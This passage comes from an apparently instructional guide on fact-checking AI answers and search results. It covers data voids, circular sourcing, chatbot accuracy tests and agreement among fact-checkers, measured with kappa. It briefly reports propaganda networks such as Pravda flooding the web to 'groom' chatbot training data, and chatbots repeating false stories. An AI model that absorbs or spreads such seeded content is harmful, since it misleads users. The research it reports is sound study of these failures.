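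A study from the University of California, Berkeley, is a much better test, because different researchers used different data. Fortune (2026) reports that they combined payroll data from Glassdoor and Square with mobile phone records of visits to fast-food restaurants, and took prices from DoorDash. They found that the law had raised weekly pay by 11% and prices by about 1.5%, and had not reduced employment. This contradicts the claim in the answer.

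A checker can't decide between two teams of economists in a few minutes, but only needs to establish that credible studies disagree, because the answer presented one estimate as settled. For a routine fact, one independent source is usually enough, and sometimes even that is unnecessary. The two articles that confirm Washington's new rate probably both rely on the state's announcement, but the state sets the rate, so no other source would be more authoritative.

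### Write the verdict and the evidence log

The checker can now give each claim a verdict:

| Claim | Does the cited page support it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The federal minimum is $7.25 | Yes | True |
| It has not risen since 2009 | Yes | True |
| Thirty states have a higher minimum | Yes, by counting | True |
| Washington's minimum will be $17.73 in January 2027 | No evidence | True, but needs another link |
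| A Big Mac cost 17% more in Denmark in 2014 | Yes | Plausible; confirm with the Times |
| Labour costs were the reason | Yes | Not established |
| California's fast-food minimum rose to $20 in April 2024 | Yes | True |
| This cut employment by 2.7% | Yes | Old estimate; studies disagree |
| A 2025 bill would raise the federal minimum to $17 by 2030 | Yes | Probably true; confirm with the bill |
| It would affect about 22 million workers | Yes | An estimate; name the institute |

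The answer does well on a check of its links, which support nine of its ten claims. But the two claims that most directly address the person's question, what happens when the minimum wage goes up, are the weakest. The overall verdict should give them more weight than the wage rates. It should also mention the missing studies, which can't be found by following the answer's links.

An entry in the evidence log can be short:

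An AI answer claimed that Washington state will have a minimum wage of $17.73 from January 2027, and it cited a CBS News list for 2026. When I opened the list on 7 October 2026, it gave $17.13 for 2026 and nothing for 2027. I then searched for "Washington state minimum wage 2027" and found the $17.73 figure in National Law Review and in IBTimes UK, which credits the state labour department. I judged the claim true, although the cited page does not support it. I did not open the department's own announcement.

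Zhou and colleagues also recommend that the checker save a copy of the answer and of each page, and mark the exact passage behind every decision. Without a copy, nobody can tell whether the checker misread the page or its owner later edited it. If new evidence appears, the checker adds a new version of the entry and keeps the old one, so a colleague can see what was known at the time.

The log is finished when someone else could repeat the check from it. Searches that found nothing are worth recording, though many people write down only the pages that supported their verdict. A colleague who sees the failed searches can skip them or try different words.

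### Mark what remains unsettled

The log should record why a claim has no clear verdict. The checker may not have had time to look. The checker may have looked and found nothing, which could mean that the claim is false, that the evidence isn't online or that the search was poor. Or there may be good evidence on both sides, as with jobs in California. More time would probably help in the first case and might help in the second, but the third would take better research.

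People who can only choose between "true" and "false" tend to force such claims into one category. Marking the claim about job losses as false would be as wrong as marking it as true. A better correction is to rewrite the sentence to match the evidence: one study found that employment fell by about 3.5% after two years, and another found no fall.

The checker can stop once they can say what kind of evidence would settle the matter. For the Danish prices, this would be a study that separates labour costs from taxes, rents and other expenses. For Washington's wage rate, it would have been a single official page.

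### How long the check takes

As an illustration, suppose that each support check takes one minute and each source check takes 3.5 minutes. The second figure is close to the average time fact-checkers needed to identify the firm behind minimumwage.com in the Stanford study. Ten claims and four publishers then take:

10 × 1 + 4 × 3.5 = 10 + 14 = 24 minutes

This budget allows too much time for some steps. Identifying CBS News takes less than 3.5 minutes, and a checker who has already opened its page can find the second claim faster than the first. But the budget leaves out the time needed to split the answer into claims, trace them to their original sources, find independent sources and write the log. Checking the claim about job losses in California could take longer than everything else combined.

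Ranking can cut the time by more than half. The question was about effects, so suppose the checker examines only the four claims about Denmark and California and the two publishers behind them. This takes 4 × 1 + 2 × 3.5 = 11 minutes instead of 24. The checker would still discover the lobbying firm and have a good chance of noticing that the two claims about effects are weak.

But they would miss the broken link for Washington, and would not learn that the 22 million figure comes from an organisation with a position on the issue. Checking one of the six skipped claims at random would take another minute and give them a one in six chance of finding the broken link.

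The risk grows with the number of claims skipped. If the six skipped claims failed at the 11% rate that Xu and colleagues found for AI Overviews, independently of one another, the chance that at least one had a bad citation would be:

1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 0.50

Good ranking should leave the safer claims until last. If those claims failed half as often, the chance would drop to about 29%. It would also be lower if failures tended to occur in the same answers.

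As a compromise, the checker can do the support check on every claim and rank only the publishers. In the example, this takes 10 + 7 = 17 minutes. The checker would find the broken link and the lobbying firm, and would miss only the Economic Policy Institute's interest in its own estimate. This works because support checks are quick, so skipping them saves little time for each problem that might be missed.

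## When searching leads the checker astray

Fact-checkers who leave a page to see what others have written about it assume that the other pages are better informed. That assumption was correct for the paediatricians' organisations in the Stanford study, because Wikipedia and news sites had already described them. It may not be correct for a story that came out yesterday, or for a phrase that only a few websites use. Many people also check claims by asking an AI tool, which may have searched the same pages.

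### Searching for false news stories

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021. Each day the researchers picked the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Participants judged whether an article's central claim was true, and some were encouraged or required to search online first. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the correct answer.

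In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true:

| Experiment | Articles and comparison | Increase in "true" ratings for false articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New articles; searchers and non-searchers | 5.7 percentage points |
| 2 | New articles; the same people before and after searching | 7.1 points |
| 3 | The articles from experiment 2, at least three months later | 6.6 points |
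| 4 | New articles about COVID-19; before and after searching | 6.7 points |
| 5 | New articles; searchers and non-searchers, with searches recorded | 10.7 points |

In the first experiment this was a relative increase of 19%, which implies that about 30% of non-searchers' ratings were wrong in this way. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly rejected a false article changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed one changed theirs to "false".

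Searching also increased belief in true articles. In experiment 5, belief in true articles rose by 15 points, more than belief in false ones, so those participants did not get worse at telling the two apart. But in experiment 2, belief in true articles rose by only 2 points. Many people seem to have taken any other coverage of a story as confirmation, which helps only if the story is true.

The effect is fairly small, and it depends partly on which articles count as false. When Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind, the results pointed in the same direction, but two of the four studies in that analysis lost statistical significance on the true-or-false measure. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, searching had the opposite effect. After looking online, 104 people found misleading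 videos less credible, and their average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

The search results people find probably explain much of the difference. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), a paper on spotting errors in AI answers, cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when the search results were mostly accurate. When the results were poor, people sometimes did worse than if they had not searched.

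Aslett and colleagues gave participants little guidance on how to search, so they tested the simple advice to look a story up, not the lateral reading that the school and college courses taught.

### Copying the article's words

In experiment 5, a browser extension recorded participants' Google results. The researchers counted a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 out of 100 from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. People who got at least 10% of their results from unreliable sites were more likely to believe a false article than people who had not searched. Those who saw only very reliable sites were neither more nor less likely to believe it. This comparison can't prove that the results caused the belief, because people who see poor results may differ in other ways.

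Search wording made a large difference to the results. About 9% of searches consisted of the article's exact headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of those results were the article itself, but the gap remained when the researchers excluded it (57% against 18%).

One false article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable publishers write about famine, but they have little reason to call it engineered.

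*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 765 of the searches about false articles. People who reached the right verdict had made more searches on average (1.82 against 1.53) and used fewer words from the headline. Later searches also tended to return better sources. People who already doubted the article may have worded their searches differently for that reason, so better wording may not fully explain their correct verdicts.

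A checker should therefore describe the event in their own words, and search again with different words if the first results all sound like the article. Likewise, pasting a sentence from an AI answer into Google carries over any unusual phrase it contains. Reading the whole results page before clicking, known as click restraint, can suggest better words. Elsweiler and colleagues simulated searches with a language model and found that weak searches improved when the next query drew on the full page of results. In their trial with real users, prompts on the search page had only a limited effect, so a reminder alone may not change how people search.

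### Data voids

A data void is a search topic on which few reliable pages exist, so unreliable ones fill the results. Aslett and colleagues give several reasons why false stories produce data voids. Low-quality sites reuse one another's stories and encourage readers to search for distinctive phrases. They also choose subjects that mainstream outlets don't cover. Most false stories never get a fact-check, and the rest may not get one for days or weeks.

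A checker who accepts a claim once three pages agree with it can easily find three in a data void. The pages might even have different authors who never copied one another. But editors who looked into the claim and found no support for it have usually published nothing, so the checker sees only the sites that published it.

The same gap can lead a chatbot that searches the web to repeat Russian propaganda because it finds nothing better on the subject. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from "grooming", in which propagandists publish large amounts of text in the hope that developers will use it to train their models. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*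 (2026).

When a search gives misleading results, a checker can search for the wider subject instead and look for an organisation that would know if the claim were true. For the famine story, that means looking up forecasts of food supplies. A checker can also search in the language of the country concerned. Caulfield told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the debunking and summarised it for him. But the choice of language can bias an AI answer. NPR cites a study in the journal *Nature* in which AI models gave more positive answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

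The evidence for both methods is thin and consists mainly of the searches about one article and Caulfield's experience. If neither method turns up a reliable source, the claim remains unresolved, however many pages repeat it. Searching again later may not be enough, since people in experiment 3 still did worse after searching for information about articles that were several months old.

### Circular sourcing

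Circular sourcing happens when several pages repeat a claim from one origin and so appear to confirm one another. Suppose that a false claim has a one in five chance of getting past a publisher who checks it. The chance that three publishers who check it separately will all print it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

If two of the pages copy the first without checking, the chance is 20%. A checker who only counts pages sees three in both cases, although the evidence is far weaker when two are copies.

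A single organisation can produce almost any number of pages that agree with one another. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that a Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. NewsGuard believes the network aims more to influence chatbots than to persuade readers directly.

Copies can also give the wrong origin. When NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally, it attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media then spread it. Someone who counted those sites would have found many that agreed, with a respected magazine as their apparent source.

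Tracing the claim to its origin works better here than finding another page. The checker looks for the report on Le Point's own website, and if it isn't there, none of the copies are evidence that the magazine published it. Pages that share an origin count as one source, as with the three articles about restaurant workers' lost pay in California. This method takes time, and the argument for it is mostly logical.

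### AI-written pages

Generative AI makes it easier to fill a data void or publish many versions of one story. *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026) describes an Alan Turing Institute report on Channel3Now, the website that first published a false name for the suspect in the 2024 murders in Southport, England. The institute concluded that the site existed to make money and that AI had generated some of the misinformation about the attack. Regent also reports that more than 2,000 AI-made websites look like news sites.

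Chatbots can mistake unreliable sites for real news outlets. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* compares tests from August 2024 and August 2025, between which chatbots began searching the web. The share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, but the share of answers that repeated false information nearly doubled to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the increase partly to AI-generated content farms, which publish large numbers of cheaply produced articles.

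These figures don't measure the share of AI-written pages in ordinary search results, and neither does the estimate in *Synthetic Sources?*, which covered only pages that AI search engines cited. Asking who is responsible for a page is safer than guessing from its style whether a person wrote it. If the checker can't identify the author or publisher, or find any sign that they do their own reporting, the page should not count as a second source. This rule may exclude some good anonymous pages, but it doesn't depend on an AI-text detector.

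### Chatbots and AI summaries as a second source

For their test, NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and a leading one worded as if it had. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines, and assessed the AI summaries on three of the engines.

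The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR looked only at the worst failures. An AI tool failed this badly if its answer did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine did if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed this badly less often than search engines, and AI summaries more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's usually did not.

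These standards are lenient to both search results and AI answers. A results page passed if it had one good link, even if a user might have clicked on another. An AI answer could avoid the worst category by raising a doubt where few people would read it. Meta AI's answer about the Ukrainian soldiers, for example, did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses had useful context and links. Fifteen stories are too few to rank the products with much confidence.

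Full Fact (2026), a British charity, published a less encouraging test in the same month. It asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims it was checking, and found 39 major errors in five months. Grok and ChatGPT both mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for one of Tel Aviv. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error, dismissing real but wrongly captioned footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

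Full Fact also repeated questions after publishing its findings, and some chatbots still got them wrong. Two versions of Gemini continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Publishing a fact-check therefore does not guarantee that a chatbot will use it.

The two tests don't necessarily conflict. NPR used written questions about stories that NewsGuard had already checked, while many of Full Fact's were about pictures and videos that had only recently begun to spread. The 39 errors are also a count, not a failure rate. Performance may also depend on the subject and the company. NewsGuard's *August AI Risk Briefing* reports that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false claims about China 53% of the time.

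A chatbot is therefore more useful for finding sources than for judging a claim. Caulfield told NPR that chatbots with web access are a good way to start investigating this kind of story. The checker should phrase the question neutrally, read the whole answer and open its links. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Anthropic's Claude failed than where it succeeded, so checking the linked sources should expose some bad answers. For a picture, a reverse image search may lead to the original, which is better evidence than a chatbot's answer about whether the picture looks real.

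### Looking for an existing fact-check

AI tools check claims much more accurately when someone has already collected good evidence for them. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024, then compared the models' answers with PolitiFact's ratings on more than 6,000 claims. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that they did not have enough information.

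The researchers scored the models with a measure called macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that rating that the model identified. The two combine as follows:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average across the six ratings, so a model can't score well just by choosing the most common one.

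Models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and models built to reason at length did only slightly better. Web search improved scores moderately but unevenly, even though PolitiFact's articles were online. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, OpenAI's search models often cited PolitiFact or other credible sources, while Google's rarely found anything relevant.

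DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of the PolitiFact articles that best matched each claim. Scores rose by 233% on average, and the best model reached 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's rating, so a model that received the right one could copy the answer. The experiment is good evidence that models can use an existing fact-check, but it gives little evidence about whether they could check a new claim from the underlying documents. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may search better.

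A person can first search the archives of PolitiFact, Full Fact or another established fact-checking organisation, as newsrooms do. If they find a match, they still have to compare the wording and date, because a fact-check of last year's unemployment figure doesn't settle a claim about this year's. The archives will often have nothing on new or obscure claims.

### When people trust the chatbot too much

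A second source helps only if people open it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. By design, three of the answers were right and three were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but for some participants the chatbot's answer was the Anopheles mosquito, which is not a single animal.

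Participants could check the chatbot's answers against any other source, and a browser extension recorded which sites they visited. Some people always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended more on what they already thought of chatbots than on the particular answer. People also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot had a friendly style.

People who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, whereas using ordinary web search did not predict better results. This finding may overstate the benefit of asking a second chatbot, because the researchers had planted the wrong answers. Another AI tool was not especially likely to repeat those, but it might repeat a mistake that came from a misleading web page or from data that many models share.

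Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend on how much they trust chatbots, so it makes sense to choose which claims to check by a fixed rule, such as opening the source for every number and every claim about a cause, however convincing the answer is. Yazan and colleagues did not test such a rule, but people who never check would at least open some sources if they followed it.

Frequent use of a chatbot might also affect how well people judge claims without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. Participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and then judged new ones alone. They were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help, but by week four their accuracy on the new items they judged alone had fallen by 15.3% from the start of the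 study.

The 21% is a favourable estimate of how much a chatbot helps, because the researchers had removed from the original 55 items six that their system misclassified. An ordinary user can't remove such items in advance and may be persuaded by the chatbot's mistakes.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the main result suggests. When people judged items alone *before* talking to the chatbot, their accuracy did not change significantly over the month, though a lasting loss should have appeared there too. All 67 people used the chatbot, so tiredness or harder items may also explain some of the decline. Each test had only four new items, which makes individual scores very uncertain.

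According to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, about a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance declined. Participants tended to do better later when the chatbot had asked them guiding questions than when it had told them the answer, though this is only a correlation, and guiding questions take longer. A checker can get some of the benefit of guiding questions by writing down a provisional verdict and the reasons for it before asking a chatbot, and then asking for evidence that might change it.

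### Why a second AI tool may repeat the mistake

Two AI tools are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. Tools with different names may run on the same model, in which case they share its training data and are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between models that were both accurate overall.

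Suppose two chatbots each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and each one's errors fall at random. Both would be wrong on about 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 questions. They would give the same wrong answer to one or two of these by chance, or two or three at the 60% rate. If the second chatbot used the same model as the first, it could repeat nearly all 20 errors. Agreement between different models is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than if their mistakes were unrelated.

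Checking an AI answer with a search engine can also fail when both rely on the same index, the collection of pages from which the engine draws its results. Microsoft told NPR that its AI services base their answers on search results, so someone who checks a Bing summary by searching Bing will probably see many of the same pages. If those pages come from a data void, two different models could summarize them accurately and still give the same false answer.

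Pavlíček and colleagues tested whether a different model helps when the evidence stays the same. They gave several models identical passages about 300 claims and had one model audit the findings of others. Using an auditor from another developer's family of models did not make the verdicts more reliable or more independent. This suggests that changing the model without changing the evidence is not enough. The result may not apply to the largest chatbots, because the passages came from a research dataset and the models were small enough to run on one machine.

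The first answer can influence the second tool as well. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which models tended to conform to answers they had seen, and another study in which telling a model to disregard an earlier score did not remove that score's influence. A checker who pastes in an AI answer and asks whether it is right therefore gets a less independent second opinion.

It is better to ask the original question again, without including the first answer, using another company's model and a different search engine. Even this can fail. When Full Fact asked about the fake Artemis II image, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini all gave the wrong answer that it was real. The checker should therefore use the second tool to find pages that the first one missed, then open them and trace where their information came from. If both tools cite the same page, the checker still has only one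 source.

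## How far professional fact-checkers agree, and how to measure it

Researchers often treat fact-checkers' verdicts as the right answers when they test other people or AI tools, as Aslett et al. and DeVerna et al. did. They therefore need to know how often a second fact-checker would reach the same verdict. In the comparisons so far, fact-checkers have nearly always agreed on whether a claim is broadly true or false, but they agree less on how false it is. They also mostly check different claims.

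### Different organisations check different claims

In *Checking how fact-checkers check*, Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, using statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. The Post's Fact Checker gives misleading claims one to four Pinocchios. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) reused her data in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* and report that it covered 1,178 checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Post. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, or 7% of PolitiFact's checks and 24% of the Post's.

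Lee and colleagues also looked at a longer period. Snopes, a site that investigates online rumours as well as political claims, published 11,639 checks between January 2016 and August 2022. A program that compared the wording of claims found a PolitiFact match for 749 of them (6.4%).

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found far more overlap. Of 513 statements from Donald Trump's first term that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, 77.4% were also in the Post's database. But the Post had tried to record every false or misleading claim Trump made in public, and its database had 30,573 entries. The same matches make up about 1% of those entries, so an overlap figure means little unless readers know which list it is a percentage of.

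Some of the 22.6% of statements may be missing because the fact-checkers disagreed about the verdict. The database included only statements with at least two Pinocchios, so the Post may have checked some of the missing ones and judged them more leniently. That would explain why 35% of the statements PolitiFact rated half true were missing, compared with about 20% of those it rated lower.

Two people who check the same AI answer can also choose different claims to check. If one looks up a wage rate and the other examines a claim about job losses, they may score the answer differently without disagreeing about any fact. An employer who wants to know whether they agree on verdicts has to give them both the same list of claims.

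### The same claim can get different ratings

An early draft of Lim's study was more pessimistic than the published version. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes the draft's summary, in which Lim reported "little agreement" between the two organisations' ratings. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.52. In the draft, Lim also reported that 14 of 70 statements received completely opposite ratings.

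Poynter (2017) pointed out that no statement had received opposite ratings. Lim had converted both scales to five points, and no statement got the best rating from one organisation and either of the two worst from the other. The "opposites" appeared only when she divided each scale into an accurate half and an inaccurate half. Two Pinocchios fell in the accurate half and Mostly False in the inaccurate half, so she counted four statements with this pair of ratings as complete disagreements. Glenn Kessler, who ran the Fact Checker, told Poynter that the line between two and three Pinocchios was fuzzy.

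In the published version, Lim concluded that the organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less in the middle of the scale. According to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, the organisations gave 49 of the 77 shared statements the same rating and another 22 a similar one.

Markowitz and colleagues compared the Washington Post's and PolitiFact's ratings of 109 Trump statements and found a moderate correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match. The true agreement may be somewhat better, because the comparison left out the mildest ratings, which tends to lower a correlation. Most of the ratings that differed were one step apart. One of the largest differences was over Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it four Pinocchios, its worst rating on this scale, while PolitiFact rated it half true because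 he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating to 521 of the 749 matching claims (69.6%). Lee and colleagues then went through the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

| Reason for the different ratings | Matches |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories, such as Miscaptioned and Satire | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
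| The two claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, and PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Fact-checkers sometimes rate the same claim differently because they focus on different facts. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a rumour that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it False because members' salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact agreed about the salaries but rated the claim Mostly False, because a 2022 spending bill had increased the budgets for members' offices.

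### Disagreements about the facts are rarer

The only contradiction was about a 2014 column by Ben Carson, who later ran for president. He wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes thought he meant them and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it Mostly False.

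The count of one contradiction in 749 matches probably overstates how far fact-checkers agree. Lee and colleagues decided which differences were minor, and some of the differences they attributed to focus could equally be disagreements about what a claim means. They also reviewed only the matches with different ratings. When they tested their matching program on Lim's data, a quarter of the matches it found were wrong, so the 521 agreements probably include some pairs of different claims that both happened to be false.

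Michelle Amazeen, a communications researcher, also found high agreement when she studied television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 150 claims from the same two campaigns, each examined by at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Fact Checker. Agreement ranged from 95% to 100%, depending on the year and the organisations involved, which implies about three disagreements in total.

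Amazeen treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same. She told Poynter she did this because the fact-checkers' rating scales did not correspond well, and that one Pinocchio was not consistently equivalent to Mostly True. Her method can show whether fact-checkers agree that something is wrong with a claim, but not whether they agree on how serious the problem is.

Markowitz and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks and looked for other fact-checks of the same statements. Snopes had checked eight of the statements and FactCheck.org had checked 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a statement was true. The four researchers also investigated ten Trump statements themselves, without consulting published fact-checks, and were unanimous on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher believed the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous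 to rate it that way.

Fact-checkers picked most of these claims because they looked false. Raters also see many correct claims and subtle errors, so their agreement could easily be lower.

### Claims with no single fact to check

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that many of the statements fact-checkers rate don't correspond to a single fact. Some contain several facts, which fact-checkers treat as one. Others are predictions, which fact-checkers rate as accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. Uscinski and Butler thought fact-checkers who do this assume that facts are never ambiguous and that politicians can't have a genuine debate about them.

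Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and so had made the kind of biased selection they criticised. According to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact checking*, she also cited the high agreement on campaign advertisements as evidence that dedicated fact-checkers' methods are sound.

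Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, replied to Amazeen that fact-checkers with the same political biases might agree because of those biases, whether or not they were right. He also thought Amazeen had ignored the difference between facts that people can verify and claims they can't, such as predictions and disputed explanations of political, social and economic events.

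Agreement among fact-checkers does not prove accuracy, because they may share a bias. But for simple facts, readers can check whether bias explains the agreement by opening the sources. A conservative and a liberal who look up the US federal minimum wage will both find $7.25.

The two sides' arguments therefore apply to different parts of an AI answer. In the minimum wage answer, Amazeen's argument applies to the wage rates and the dates of past increases. Uscinski and Butler's argument applies to the estimate that a bill would affect 22 million workers, which is a prediction. Uscinski's point about causes applies to the claim that California's law cut employment by 2.7%. Lee and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a 2015 comparison, where three fact-checking organisations agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

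Splitting an answer into single claims deals with the objection about statements that contain several facts. It does not help with predictions or claims about causes, but raters can still agree on narrower questions about them. For example, two raters with opposite views on the minimum wage can both confirm that the cited page contains the 2.7% figure and that another study found no job losses.

### How laypeople compare with fact-checkers

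Many raters are not trained fact-checkers, so an employer also needs to know how closely their judgments match those of professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The laypeople, 1,128 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, rated articles' accuracy from the headline and opening lines. Some also saw the publisher's name, which slightly improved their agreement with the fact-checkers.

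Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans. These averages correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as strongly as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

A single layperson may still be less reliable than a single fact-checker. Averaging removes many individual errors, and because fact-checkers disagree with each other fairly often, a group needs only moderate accuracy to match them. The task also differed from much of a rater's work. People can often tell from a headline that a story is implausible, but to check whether a cited page supports a claim, they have to open the page. If ten raters all skip that step, averaging their ratings won't make up for the missing information.

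### Allowing for lucky agreement

Two checkers can agree often without being very good at finding errors. Suppose they both judge whether the cited pages support each of 100 claims:

| | Second checker: supported | Second checker: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checker: supported | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| First checker: unsupported | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 15 = 85 claims, so their raw agreement is 85%. But both chose "supported" most of the time, and would often have agreed even if they had given their verdicts at random. To estimate how often, multiply their shares for each verdict and add the results:

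0.78 × 0.77 + 0.22 × 0.23 ≈ 0.65

Cohen's kappa (κ) compares the agreement they achieved beyond this with the most they could have achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa of 0.57 is a better guide than the 85% raw agreement to how well these two checkers agree about errors. Of the 30 claims that at least one checker marked as unsupported, both marked only 15.

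Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose the two checkers still disagreed on 15 claims, split as before, but both marked 84 claims as supported and only one as unsupported. Raw agreement would again be 85%, but chance agreement would rise to about 84% and kappa would fall to about 0.04. A low kappa on a set of claims with hardly any errors may therefore be weak evidence about the checkers' skill. It is best to report the full table as well, so that readers can see how many errors there were.

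The high agreement on campaign advertisements may partly reflect the same problem. If two organisations each rated 95% of the claims as inaccurate, they would agree on about 90% of them by chance alone. The American Press Institute does not give the number of true and false verdicts, so nobody can calculate kappa from its table.

Ordinary kappa also counts every disagreement equally. On a five-point scale, a difference between Half True and Mostly False lowers it as much as a difference between True and False. Weighted kappa counts ratings that are close together as partial agreement. Ordinary kappa works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a page contains a figure, but weighted kappa usually makes more sense for scales like PolitiFact's.

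### Why a second checker helps less than expected

Suppose a set of AI answers contains 100 errors, and each of two checkers misses 30 of them. If they make their mistakes independently, the number that both miss is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9

Adding the second checker would cut the number of missed errors from 30 to 9. But checkers who use the same search engine may both find the same misleading page. Suppose such a page hides 20 of the errors from both of them, and each independently misses an eighth of the other 80. Each checker still misses 20 + 10 = 30 errors, so they look as good as before when tested separately. But the number that both miss is now:

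20 + (1/8 × 1/8 × 80) = 21.25

The second checker now catches about 9 extra errors instead of 21. A third checker who found the same page would hardly help, because 20 of the errors would stay hidden no matter how many people looked.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are not always independent of each other. In April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine shortly before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false and cited Snopes' article. Any mistake in Snopes' article could have carried over to PolitiFact's. PolitiFact's editors face a similar risk when they vote on a rating after reading the same report.

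Measures of agreement can hide this problem. Among the 100 errors in the example, kappa is 0 when the two checkers miss errors independently. When the misleading page fools them both, kappa rises to about 0.58, although more than twice as many errors get past both of them. To detect shared mistakes, an employer needs to include some claims whose answers it has already established from other evidence.

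## Which fact-checking practices fit a rater's work

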